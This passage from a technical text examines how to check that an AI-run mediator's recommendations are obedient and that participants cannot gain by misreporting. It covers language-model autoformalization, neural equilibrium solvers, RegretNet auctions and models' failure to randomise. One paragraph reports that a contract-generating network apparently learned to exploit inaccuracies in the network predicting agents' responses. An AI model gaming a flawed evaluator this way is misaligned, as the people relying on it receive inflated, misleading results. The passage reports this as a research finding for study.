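| 0, 0.5, 0.5 (coin toss) | no limit | 4.5 |

Among these rules, the ones that tolerate larger errors in x give lower average payoffs. An operator who tunes a network to maximise the average subject to obedience will tend to get a rule that is only just obedient for the assumed table. A small error in the payoffs is then enough to make the claim false.

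The size of the errors depends on where the payoffs come from. If the participants report them, the obedience claim holds for those who know their own payoffs and report them honestly, so it depends on the second claim. If the operator estimates them from past cases, she should publish the margin of error and check the rule for every payoff within that margin. With an estimate of 7 and a margin of 1.5, the payoff could be as high as 8.5, where rule A fails.

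A mediator that works from written statements may use a language model to infer the payoffs. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes such a system for analysing decisions. A language model reads the user's account of a situation, proposes up to ten strategies for each of two players and fills in the payoff table. Ordinary software then computes the equilibria. This computation is exact, but any mistake in the table carries over into the results.

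The available tests of such inference used models that are now old. In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o could mostly infer an appropriate table from realistic descriptions without numbers. *Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024) measured the effect of omitting the payoffs. For Hawk-Dove, a standard game with the same structure as Yield/Go, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a correct formal version 96.4 percent of the time when the text stated the payoffs and 77.8 percent when it did not. For matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, the figures were 68.5 and 34.2 percent.

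Current models probably do better, but recognising the game is only part of the task. A table with 9 in place of 7 is still a Hawk-Dove game, because the order of the payoffs is the same, but rule A is obedient for only one of the two tables. A letter may well reveal that the party would most like to win outright, but it is much less likely to reveal whether winning is worth 7 or 9 on a scale where a compromise is worth 6.

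### How far the incentive exception reaches

Canetti and colleagues say that zero-knowledge proofs have been hard to put to real-life use because in many potential applications it is unclear which formal statement to prove. They call their own field an exception, since economists widely agree on how to define incentive compatibility and the related condition that nobody loses by taking part.

The exception is strongest in auctions, where a bidder's type is what an item is worth to her and her payoff is that value minus what she pays. Even there, the statement depends on which values are possible. In one of their examples, a seller sets one price for the first 50 percent chance of winning an item and another for the remaining 50 percent. If half the buyer's reported value is below the first price, she gets nothing. Otherwise she buys the first chance, and also the second if half her reported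 value is at least the second price. They prove that honest reporting is optimal for every possible value exactly when the first price is no higher than the second.

Now suppose the prices are 4 and 3. An honest buyer with a value of 7.50 gets nothing, because half of that is 3.75, which is less than 4. By claiming 8, she gets the item for 7 and gains 0.50. If values must be whole numbers, though, no buyer gains by lying. A buyer with a value of 7 would only break even by claiming 8, and one with a value of 8 already wins honestly. Whether these prices are incentive compatible therefore depends on whether the statement allows fractional values.

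The definition of strategyproofness takes the types and payoff functions as given. A dispute has no counterpart to "value minus price", so someone has to supply them for a mediator described in prose. Obedience is similar, and its statement also has a standard form. An earlier version of the same paper covered a hidden correlated equilibrium, with a proof to the players of obedience and faithful randomisation. Neutrality has no agreed form. Canetti and colleagues list "various forms of fairness" among the things a designer could prove, provided she can state them precisely. They add that some requirements are hard to state this way, for instance when a regulator cares more about the spirit of a law than its letter, and that somebody may then have to look at the mechanism directly.

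For the sample announcement, the exception therefore settles the general form of two of the three formulas, but not the payoffs, the range of types or the tolerance, and it helps little with "alike".

### How well language models translate prose into formulas

An operator may ask a language model to draft the formulas. Recent studies of this kind of translation mostly concern software, where a specification precisely defines what a program must do and a verifier is a tool that proves the program does it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger of an incomplete specification with a request to sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's test set includes 182 defective pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier,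 and the verifier accepts all of them.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models translate prose into correct specifications in *Verus-SpecGym*. They gave models 581 programming problems in prose and ran the resulting specifications against the official tests and against inputs that human competitors had devised to break faulty solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 percent of the problems, compared with 51.1 to 57.8 percent for other frontier models and 21.5 to 25.5 percent for open-source models. Models often wrote faulty specifications for problems they could solve in code. If a model had an independent 77.8 percent chance of translating each of the announcement's three claims correctly, it would get all three right less than half the time.

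The errors in that study fall into three groups, and each could also occur when someone translates a mediator's announcement. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, and a translator might likewise leave out the range of payoffs. Others accepted wrong outputs, as the coarse condition does when it accepts rules that people will disobey. The rest rejected valid outputs. If an operator had promised only that people could gain very little by deviating, requiring exact obedience would wrongly reject a rule that kept that promise.

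Some requirements are harder to translate than others. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translating requirements into a logic for statements about the order of events reached or approached perfect performance on 11 of 15 requirements. The paper recommends that a person check complex requirements that use implication. Obedience is a requirement of this type: if the mediator recommends a and the other side obeys, then the player does not gain by choosing a′ instead. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) found that models given only a few worked examples struggled to turn descriptions into game trees, particularly when players could not see everything that had happened. Participants in a mediated game are always in that position, because each sees only her own recommendation.

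A second model can check the first one's translation, but comparing it directly with the original text is unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model acting as judge missed 26 percent of the failures that their tests caught. Amster and colleagues built a larger test set of 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faithful translations it accepted and the share of defective ones it caught. A judge given both texts at once scored between 79.6 and 84.0 percent.

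They think part of the problem is that a model that has just read "sort a list" expects to find sorting in the formula. They instead had one model put the formula into plain English without seeing the requirement, and another compare that paraphrase with the requirement. This raised the scores to between 87.9 and 93.1 percent. If someone had translated the sample announcement using the coarse condition, a good blind paraphrase would read: "Before the advice arrives, neither side expects to gain by committing to a fixed action." A reader could see that the operator had announced something else. But the advantage shrinks with better judges. The strongest one in the study, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 percent by direct comparison, and a variant of the two-step method improved little on that.

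In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) turn the paraphrase back into a formula, so that software can check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. But a rule can pass and still be mistranslated, because both formulas can contain the same misreading. For example, a model could translate "neither side does better" as "neither side does better on average" both times.

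Results on textbook programs, competition mathematics and traffic rules are only indirect evidence about mediators. The items in *claimcheck* are also short, and many of the planted errors are plain negations, which are easy to spot. The likely errors in translating an announcement are subtler, such as a missing "for every" or a wrong payoff.

### Who should sign off the translation

People make these mistakes too. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) found a handful of specifications that trivial programs could satisfy. It attributed them partly to careless machine translation and partly to incomplete human-written originals. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check showed that returning an empty list always satisfied it.

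Asking the participants to approve the formulas would not help much. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people formal specifications for a team in a game of capture the flag and asked whether each would guarantee a win. On average, people chose the right answer out of three 45 percent of the time. They leaned towards approval, so they did well on valid specifications but were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were especially prone to overconfidence. Writing the logical symbols out in English made no significant difference.

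Concrete cases work better. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and reports a study in which software showed 15 professional developers test cases on which candidate programs disagreed. The share of programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method carries over easily to an announcement. Participants could answer questions like these:

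- The mediator tells you to yield. You then learn who insures the other side, and you would now do better by going. Has the operator broken her promise?
- You and the other side agree to ignore the advice, and both of you do better. Did she promise that this could not happen?
- You could gain £2,000 by disobeying. Is that small enough to ignore?
- Would you rather win outright, or have an even chance of a compromise and a much larger win?

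The answers to the first three questions determine the quantifiers and the tolerance. The answer to the last can show the order of a participant's payoffs and how far apart they are.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a written record for audits that use zero-knowledge proofs. A software architect and a machine-learning engineer record the purpose of the audit, what is being audited and the choice of proof system, so that it is clear who is responsible for these decisions. Auditors then assess the proofs against the legal requirements. A mediator needs a similar record, but technical staff cannot complete it alone because they do not know what the participants want.

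The operator should sign to confirm that the formulas state what she announced, but others should sign too, because she gains from every loose reading. The participants, or their representative, should approve the payoffs and the answers to the test cases. A game theorist whom the operator does not employ should confirm that the formulas match those answers. A language model can draft the formulas and look for cases on which two readings disagree, but it cannot take responsibility for the result. All three parties should sign before testing begins, and the operator should publish the signed translation alongside the commitment c, so that she cannot later change the rule or the meaning of her announcement unnoticed.

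## Checking that following the recommendation pays

Once the parties have agreed on the payoffs and the tolerance ε, testing obedience for a single game takes only arithmetic. The tester needs the payoff table and the probability with which the mediator recommends each combination of actions. For every participant, recommended action a and alternative a′, she computes the average gain on the left-hand side of the obedience condition. The mediator passes for that game if none of these gains exceeds ε.

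With n participants and m actions each, there are n·m·(m − 1) inequalities, since each participant can receive any of m recommendations and has m − 1 alternatives to each. Each inequality contains a sum of m^(n−1) terms, one for each combination of recommendations to the other participants.

| Participants | Actions each | Inequalities | Terms in each | Terms in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
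| 3 | 8 | 168 | 64 | 10,752 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 524,288 | about 21 million |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | about 550 billion | about 44 trillion |

A laptop can check the first three rows in about a second. Each extra participant adds few inequalities but makes every inequality m times as long. In the last row, the payoff table alone would have about 44 trillion entries, too many to write down.

### Large games

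Games with many participants usually have structure that shortens the sums. Marris and colleagues mention two compact forms. In a graphical game, each participant's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. If each of twenty participants has two actions and three neighbours, each inequality has 2³ = 8 terms instead of 524,288, because the other sixteen participants don't affect that participant's gain. In a polymatrix game, a participant's payoff is the sum of her payoffs in separate two-player games against each of the others, so each inequality has 19 × 2 = 38 terms.

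The tester still needs the matching probabilities, such as how often the mediator sends each combination of recommendations to a participant and her three neighbours. If the mediator only ever uses a short list of combinations, she can add these up directly. If she only has a program that draws recommendations, she can run it many times on the same reports and average what each participant would have gained by switching. If no switch can gain or lose anyone more than 1 unit, then by a standard statistical bound, about 134,000 runs make her 95 percent sure that none of the 40 true gains exceeds its estimate by more than 0.01. This number of runs doesn't depend on how many combinations of actions the game has. It applies to gains weighted by how often the recommendation occurs, and limiting the gain after a rare recommendation would take many more runs.

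Games with several moves are harder to check. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) notes that a computer can find a correlated equilibrium of a table game in polynomial time, so the work grows only moderately with the size of the table. But a game tree, which shows who moves when and what they know, can be exponentially smaller than the equivalent table. A participant who faces twenty yes-or-no decisions has 2^20, or about a million, complete plans. Testing every switch from one plan to another would take about a trillion inequalities for that participant alone. An operator who mediates a long negotiation should therefore say whether her obedience claim covers whole plans or one decision at a time.

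### What a single recommendation reveals

Participants never see the probabilities used in the test. Each sees only her own recommendation and, later, perhaps what the others did. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states the obedience condition as a comparison of expected payoffs given the recommendation received. The comparison therefore depends on every recommendation the others might have received, including combinations the mediator did not draw this time.

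For the two drivers at the crossing, going alone is worth 1 and a crash is worth −100. A driver who sees "go" does best to obey if the chance that the other driver also sees "go" is below about 1 in 100. If she crosses safely, she learns that the other driver stopped this time, but she can't tell whether the mediator sends both drivers through once in a million uses or once in fifty. Obeying is a mistake in the second case. An execution proof doesn't help, since both mediators can produce the same recommendation, just as rules A and B could in the Yield/Go game.

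Records of past sessions would help if the mediator used the same distribution every time. But a neural rule may use a different distribution for each list of reports, and if lists rarely repeat, the records will usually contain only one draw from each distribution. Someone therefore has to examine the distributions themselves.

### Testing the rule on sampled games

A tester with access to the rule can draw many games at random, run the rule on each and do the arithmetic. Suppose she tests 3,000 games and finds no violations. If the rule failed in a fraction v of all games, the chance of finding none would be (1 − v)^3000, which is 5 percent when v is about 0.1 percent. She can therefore be 95 percent confident that the violation rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. That still allows about 1,000 violations in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would have to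 test about 3 million games.

The calculation also assumes that the operator fixed the rule before the test and that the test games come from the same population as the real ones. It limits how often violations occur, but not how large they are. A rule could pass even if a participant would lose everything by obeying it in a few games that the test missed.

### The Neural Equilibrium Solver

The Neural Equilibrium Solver, the 2022 network by Marris and colleagues that finds approximate equilibria, shows how these assumptions can fail. It does not output probabilities directly. For the full obedience condition, it outputs a penalty α_i(a, a′) of zero or more for each participant i, each action a that the mediator may recommend to her and each alternative a′. A fixed formula then turns the penalties into probabilities. In its simplest version, the probability of recommending a combination s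 is proportional to

exp(−Σ_i Σ_a′ α_i(s_i, a′) · [u_i(a′, s_−i) − u_i(s)])

Here s_i is the action that s recommends to participant i, and s_−i is what it recommends to the others. The term in square brackets is what participant i would gain by playing a′ instead of s_i, which Marris and colleagues call the deviation gain. Combinations in which someone would gain by deviating become less likely, and a larger penalty strengthens this effect.

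Each deviation gain is the difference between two entries in the payoff table, so the network doesn't have to estimate it. At each step, the training program uses these differences to calculate every average gain under the current probabilities. It then raises a penalty where the average gain exceeds the tolerance and lowers it where the gain falls short. Training thus repeats the obedience test on randomly generated games and needs no examples with known solutions.

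The drivers' game is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the penalty for switching from "go" to "stop" is 0.023 for each driver, and the penalty for the opposite switch is zero. The formula then makes both drivers stop about a third of the time, lets each go alone about a third of the time, and sends both through about once in 300 uses. A driver who sees "go" faces a risk of almost 1 percent that the other driver is going too, so going is worth barely more than stopping. The drivers do best to obey the mediator, but they average almost nothing from it, compared with half a unit each from an ordinary traffic light. This rule is very nearly the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the one closest to picking combinations uniformly at random. Marris and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria are weak and have low payoffs, and their network can be trained to aim for high total payoffs instead.

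Accuracy is measured by the gap, which is the sum of the amounts by which each participant's largest gain from deviating exceeds the tolerance. Participants whose gain is within the tolerance add nothing, so the gap is zero if the distribution meets the condition. The results in the table below are from 128 sampled two-player games for each size, with payoffs scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

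| Actions per player | Gap when picking uniformly | Gap for a network trained on this size | Gap for a network trained on 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.027 | 4.44 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

The networks do well on games of the size they trained on. If one standard deviation of the payoffs were worth £10,000, a gap of 0.016 would be £160. But these gaps are for the weaker coarse condition, so they don't establish obedience. The samples are also small. Even if all 128 games had passed, the tester could only have concluded that the violation rate was below about 2.3 percent.

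The last column is more worrying because the network trained on games with 8 actions had no measurable gap on larger games, but did four times worse than picking combinations uniformly on games with 4 actions. An operator who had tested it only on games with 8, 16 and 32 actions would have seen excellent results, then given useless advice to people with four options.

A recent successor, *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026), removes this particular weakness by training one network on all sizes from 2 to 16 actions per player. In one of its experiments on designing incentives, a second network generates contracts that pay two agents according to the results of their work, and the first network predicts how the agents will respond. According to these predictions, the contracts raised the employer's average payoff by 0.25. When the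 researchers recomputed the responses with an exact solver, the improvement was only 0.05, and the share of contracts that did the employer no harm fell from 79 to 52 percent.

Thoma and colleagues suspect that the second network had learned to exploit inaccuracies in the first. The comparison shows that accuracy on random games is a poor guide once somebody is optimising the inputs. Participants in a mediated dispute may also optimise their inputs, on a smaller scale, by trying different reports to see which brings them better advice. The comparison doesn't show how much anyone would gain by disobeying, because the solver looks for one particular equilibrium.

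Other researchers have moved to games that a payoff table describes badly. *BRAID* (2026) predicts equilibria of security games on networks, where a member's exposure depends on what connected members do. It notes that the Neural Equilibrium Solver cannot represent who interacts with whom.

### Checking every distribution before using it

The operator can avoid these problems by running the obedience test in every session. The mediator's program would work in four steps:

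1. The network reads the reports and the payoffs and produces a distribution.
2. Ordinary code works out every inequality for that distribution.
3. If all of them hold, the code draws a combination from the distribution and sends out the recommendations.
4. If any of them fails, the code discards the distribution and uses a fallback.

All four steps belong to the committed program, so the execution proof covers them. As long as the fallback is also obedient, any recommendation with a valid proof comes from a distribution that passed the test. If the network is badly trained, or a participant finds reports that confuse it, the program uses the fallback more often, but its recommendations are still obedient.

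The check adds very little computation. For three participants with eight actions each, it has 10,752 terms, while a network with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications for every token it reads. A proposed distribution can also be easy to check even when finding one is hard. The exact solver that Marris and colleagues used for comparison failed on every game with 32 actions per player, but the check for such a game has only 1,984 inequalities of 32 terms each.

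An obedient fallback always exists because every finite game has at least one correlated equilibrium. For small games, the program can compute one with an exact solver. In tests by Marris and colleagues, the solver took about 0.05 seconds per game, while the network handled 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds. A mediator advising two sides in a dispute could therefore use the exact solver every time. The network is more useful to a navigation service that has to answer thousands of requests a second.

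| | Testing sampled games | Checking every distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Statistical, at a stated confidence | Holds for each session with a valid proof |
| Depends on the choice of test games | Yes | No |
| Depends on how well the network works | Yes | No |
| Requires explicit probabilities | No, but repeated runs give only estimates | Yes |
| Depends on correct payoffs | Yes | Yes |

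Per-session checking also enforces the stricter reading of "ignoring our advice", which requires obedience for every pair of reports. If each distribution passes on its own, any average of them also passes. Per-session checking cannot show that honest reporting is advantageous, since it covers only one list of reports.

An operator might go further and leave the network out of the proof. She would commit to the distribution, then prove that it satisfies the inequalities and that the recommendations came from it. This would take far less computation than proving a run of a large network, and it would establish obedience just as well. But the participants would lose the evidence that the committed rule chose the distribution. Most games have many correlated equilibria, so the operator could pick one by hand in each session to suit whichever side she preferred.

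### Language models that have to randomise

Checking each session requires the probabilities as numbers. When the mediator is a language model, the operator may instead write the distribution into the prompt and tell the model to choose accordingly. The model's choices can then follow a different distribution, even if the one in the prompt is obedient.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, repeating each request 100 times in separate calls. When the stated probability of "1" was 49 percent, all eight answered "0" nearly every time. Once it passed 50 percent, they switched to "1". Yang and Zhang also set Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to the maximum, with almost no effect.

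A mediator with this habit would recommend the most likely combination in every session. If its prompt gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the Yield/Go game, it would tell both sides to yield every time, and each side would then gain by going. Understanding the task does not prevent the error. In one of Yang and Zhang's tests, five models had to assign an ambiguous genetic reading to one of two genes. All five worked out that they should pick gene A 40 percent of the time, but they almost never picked it.

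In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on fifteen standard distributions with 1,000 samples each. When every sample came from a separate call, ten of the eleven failed a statistical test on all fifteen distributions. One distribution was a biased coin that should come up "1" 70 percent of the time. Eight models missed that target by roughly 30 percentage points, the error a model makes by always answering "1".

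*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such errors help an opponent in a game. A model had to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, while an attacker who had observed the model's tendencies chose one to attack. The attacker would succeed 75 percent of the time if the model chose uniformly at random, but succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time against three recent Gemini models, because each hardly ever inspected one of the servers.

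In the same study, Yang and Zhang asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit and measured the probability the model gave each one. One digit had a probability of 66 percent. In the version from before the final stages of training, no digit had more than 14 percent. Those stages reward correct answers, and Yang and Zhang suggest that this teaches models to settle on the single most likely answer.

Models come closer to the target when they make many choices in one conversation, because they balance later answers against earlier ones. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports cases in which larger models' samples fit the target better than a true random sampler's. But balancing makes the choices predictable. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to avoid values it had recently produced. A driver who knew that a mediator had just shown "go" several times in a row could guess that someone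 would soon be shown "stop", and the obedience condition assumes that she has no such information. The averages also remained poor for most models. When Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 samples in one response, the median model passed the test on only 7 percent of the distributions.

Newer models may do better, so an operator who relies on a model's own choices should measure those choices. An execution proof will not reveal the problem because it covers only one seed, and the model might have produced the same recommendation with almost any other seed.

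The remedy is to make the random draw outside the model. Gu and colleagues found that models of moderate size could reliably turn a random number in the prompt into a choice from a simple distribution. Letting the model write and run its own code was less reliable, because the environment that ran the code could start from the same seed each time. A mediator has no need to use the model for the draw. The model can write out the probabilities as a table, and ordinary code can then test the table for obedience and make the draw with the seed r. The four-step program above works the same way whether a specialised network or a language model supplies the distribution.

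### An equilibrium that only the organiser knows

A participant might accept all this and still object that the operator can see the distribution and she cannot. Earlier versions of the paper by Canetti and colleagues describe how an organiser can run a hidden correlated equilibrium by proving only obedience and faithful randomisation:

1. The organiser commits to a map that assigns a combination of actions to every possible string of random bits.
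2. She proves in zero knowledge that if the string is uniformly random, the resulting recommendations are obedient.
3. Nature, meaning some source that no interested party controls, draws the string.
4. She privately tells each participant her own action and proves in zero knowledge that it follows from the string and the committed map.

In the earlier work on replacing a mediator with conversation, everyone knew the equilibrium. Here, participants learn only their own recommendations and that the equilibrium is obedient.

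If the strings have ten bits, for example, the map is a list of 1,024 combinations, and the probability of a combination is the number of times it appears divided by 1,024. To test whether a participant would gain by playing a′ when she sees a, one adds up her gain from switching in every entry that recommends a to her and divides by 1,024. The first proof shows that every such result is within the tolerance without revealing the list.

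The organiser must commit to the map before she knows the string. Otherwise, she could put the combination she wanted at the position the string selects and arrange the rest of the list so that the whole list was still obedient. Both proofs would be valid even though she had chosen the outcome.

If participants can see the string and the organiser lists the combinations in an obvious order, such as the order of the payoff table, a participant may also be able to guess from the string what the others were told to do. The organiser can prevent this by committing in advance to a secret string of her own and combining it with the one from nature, so that nobody else can work out the combined string.

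The procedure requires no proof about honest reporting, because the participants don't report anything. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a similar method could run a hidden communication equilibrium, in which participants do report. This method would combine zero-knowledge proofs with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. They warn that this often takes far more computation and gives participants new ways to manipulate the process, and that a large enough group could corrupt the result.

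A more modest combination is possible for a neural mediator that already receives reports. After the reports arrive, the program computes a distribution. The operator commits to it as a list of combinations and proves that the list is obedient for the agreed payoffs. The participants contribute to the random string only after this proof. Each participant then receives her own recommendation with a proof that it came from the list.

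## Checking that misreporting does not pay

A mediator's program can test obedience in every session using only the distribution it is about to draw from. Testing honesty is harder because it also requires knowing how the rule would have handled reports that nobody sent.

A rule that rewards lying favours people who know how to lie well. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, recall that some parents in Boston misreported their preferences to game the school assignment system, while others did not. Boston replaced the system with a strategyproof one on grounds of fairness.

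### What a search for lies can establish

For participant i and a list t of everyone's true types, regret, the most she could gain by misreporting, is

regret_i(t) = max over t_i′ of u_i(t_i, M(t_i′, t_−i)) − u_i(t_i, M(t_i, t_−i))

As before, M is the rule and t_i′ is a report that participant i could send. The maximum includes the honest report, so regret is never negative. A rule is strategyproof up to tolerance ε if regret is at most ε for every participant and every list of types.

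If each participant can send only a few different reports, a tester can try them all. If two sides each have 20 possible types, there are 400 lists of types. Each side has 19 possible lies on each list, which makes 15,200 comparisons. Nobody can do this for the 10^20 lists in the earlier example with ten participants, or when reports are amounts of money or written statements.

The tester then has to search for lies that gain something, and a search gives only a lower bound on regret. If she finds a lie that gains 0.2, regret is at least 0.2. If she tries a thousand lies and none gains anything, one she hasn't tried may still gain something.

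*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) gives an example of how much a search for gains from misreporting can miss. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. A bidder values the item at 1, and her rival's bid is equally likely to be any of four sampled values between 0.775 and 0.85. If the tester tries only bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, lying appears to gain the bidder nothing, because the first four always lose and a bid of 1 wins but leaves no profit. But a bid just above 0.85 would always win and leave a profit of almost 0.15.

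A more sophisticated search, gradient ascent, starts from one report and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises the payoff. It works on networks with thousands of inputs, but it can stop at a report that no small change improves and miss a very different one with a higher payoff.

### RegretNet

Researchers first built such a search into the training of auction mechanisms. In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out which strategyproof auction of a single item earns the seller the most. Theorists have made little progress on auctions of several items since then, and Curry and colleagues note that the best strategyproof auction for two bidders and two items was still unknown in 2020. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) proposed using a neural network, RegretNet, to learn an auction instead.

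RegretNet takes the bids and returns each bidder's chance of winning each item, along with her payment. Its design ensures that it never gives away more of an item than there is, and that no honest bidder pays more than the expected value of what she receives. It does not ensure strategyproofness, so the training has to encourage it. At each step, the training program draws random valuations and uses gradient ascent to look for a profitable lie for each bidder. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

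−(total payments) + Σ_i λ_i · (regret found for i) + (ρ/2) · (total regret found)²

The program raises the multipliers λ_i and ρ as training proceeds, so regret becomes more and more expensive.

The learned auctions came close to the best known revenue with what the paper called "negligibly small regret". Some earned slightly more than the best incentive-compatible auction, which was possible only because they were not quite incentive compatible and their revenue was calculated as if everyone bid honestly. If a mediator outperforms the theoretical optimum, its operator therefore has reason to suspect that participants can gain by lying to it.

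*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out that some regret remains in these auctions, and that RegretNet's users can only measure it empirically. The evidence that the training worked comes from the same kind of search that guided the training.

### Certifying one list of valuations

Curry and colleagues replaced the search with an exact calculation. They wrote a RegretNet-style network as an integer program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying by weights and adding, and these steps are already linear. The exception is the ReLU, the step mentioned earlier that turns negative numbers into zero. If z is the number going in, y is the number coming out, and z is known to lie between l and u, four constraints and a variable δ that must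 be 0 or 1 describe it exactly:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·δ
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. When δ is 0, the first and third force y to be zero.

To certify a bidder, one fixes everyone's true valuations and the other bidders' bids, makes her own bid a variable and uses a solver to find the bid that maximises her payoff. The solver divides the problem into cases according to the values of the δs. It discards a case once it can prove that no bid in that case beats the best found so far. When no cases remain, it has found her best possible misreport, and the computed regret is exact apart from rounding.

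The original RegretNet did not fit this format. Curry and colleagues replaced two of its smooth functions with ones made of straight segments. The rule that no honest bidder overpays was harder to fit, because it computes the payment by multiplying two variables. In one version, they kept the rule and used a slower solver that can handle such products. In the other, they dropped the guarantee and penalised overcharging during training instead. This second version still overcharged someone in about 5 percent of the cases tested, by very small amounts.

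The table gives average results for items worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder. The rows for two bidders show the first bidder's regret.

| Auction | Regret found by search | Certified regret | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bidder, two items | 0.014 | 0.019 | 26 seconds |
| The same, trained to be easier to certify | 0.003 | 0.004 | 7 seconds |
| Two bidders, two items | 0.009 | 0.014 | 14 seconds |
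| Two bidders, two items, no built-in limit on payments | 0.006 | 0.011 | 5 seconds |

In the last row, the search found only about half of the regret. The searched averages come from 3,000 random lists of valuations and the certified averages from 1,000 different lists, but the difference is too large to be chance, because the reported spread implies that the averages in that row should be accurate to within about 0.001. The search was also thorough, with 1,000 steps of gradient ascent for each list.

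These amounts are small compared with a maximum payoff of 2. If one unit were worth £10,000, a certified regret of 0.019 would be £190. However, regret was very uneven and reached about 0.1, or £1,000, in a few cases.

Each certificate covers one bidder and one list of valuations, so an average over 1,000 random lists doesn't limit the regret on another list. Making the true valuations variable would extend the certificate to all lists, but each valuation would then be multiplied by a chance of winning, which would make the problem much harder. Adding items also slows the solver. With two bidders and three items, the average time rose to 161 seconds.

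A certificate of this kind can still help a participant in a dispute. After a session, the operator can run the calculation on the reports received. If a participant reported honestly, the result gives an upper limit on what that participant could have gained by lying in that session.

However, the operator shouldn't build this calculation into the mediator, even though a program can include the obedience test. If the program switched to a fallback whenever certified regret exceeded the tolerance, a participant might choose her report to trigger or avoid the fallback. The certificate would not cover this, because it applies only to the network and not to the network combined with the fallback.

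### Verifying every list of bids

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, cover all possible bids at once by checking monotonicity, a simpler property than regret. They consider deterministic single-item auctions in which losers pay nothing and no honest winner pays more than the item is worth to her. An allocation rule is monotone if a winner would still win after raising her bid while the other bids stay the same. Myerson's theory implies that such an auction is strategyproof exactly when the allocation rule is monotone and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won her the item.

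Suppose the rule is monotone and a bidder would win with any bid above 0.4, given the others' bids. She effectively faces a fixed price of 0.4, so she has no reason to lie, like the publisher who could buy Goethe's poem at a sealed price of 700.

Now suppose the rule is not monotone, and a bidder wins with bids between 0.4 and 0.6, loses between 0.6 and 0.7, and wins again above 0.7. If her value is 0.65, she loses by bidding honestly, but by bidding 0.5 she wins, pays 0.4 and gains 0.25. Changing the payments wouldn't help, because the price must be the same for every winning bid, or she would choose the bid with the lowest price. A single price low enough for a bidder with a value of 0.5 to want the item is also low enough for a bidder with a value of 0.65.

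Guo and colleagues study bidders whose values are correlated, so one person's bid is evidence of what the others would pay. The allocation that would earn the most in principle is then rarely monotone, and for three or more bidders even approximating the best strategyproof auction is computationally intractable in general. They train a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each to imitate the ideal allocation. The network is too small to reproduce the fine detail that makes up most of the violations of monotonicity, so its allocation is often monotone even though the ideal one is not.

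To check this, they put two copies of the network into one integer program. Both copies receive the same bids, except that bidder i bids b_i in the first and a higher amount b_i′ in the second. The constraints require that i wins in the first copy and that a particular rival, or nobody, wins in the second. The solver looks for the largest difference between b_i′ and b_i. If the answer is zero, or no solution exists, i never loses the item in this way by raising her bid. Each pair of winner and replacement needs its own program, so there are n² programs for n bidders, or 25 for five. All the bids are variables, so the result covers every combination of bids. The awkward products do not arise because the check only concerns who wins.

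When the check fails, the solver returns a pair of bids showing that a winner can lose by bidding more. Guo and colleagues then have three options. They can start again with new random weights, which was enough for most of the distributions they tried. They can continue training with a heavy penalty on the counterexamples. If neither works, they can repair the auction after the bids arrive by setting the provisional winner's price to the highest bid with which she would have lost. In the example above, the price would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. A bidder with a value of 0.65 would still lose, but she could no longer gain by lying. This repair always produces a strategyproof auction, though it sometimes leaves the item unsold.

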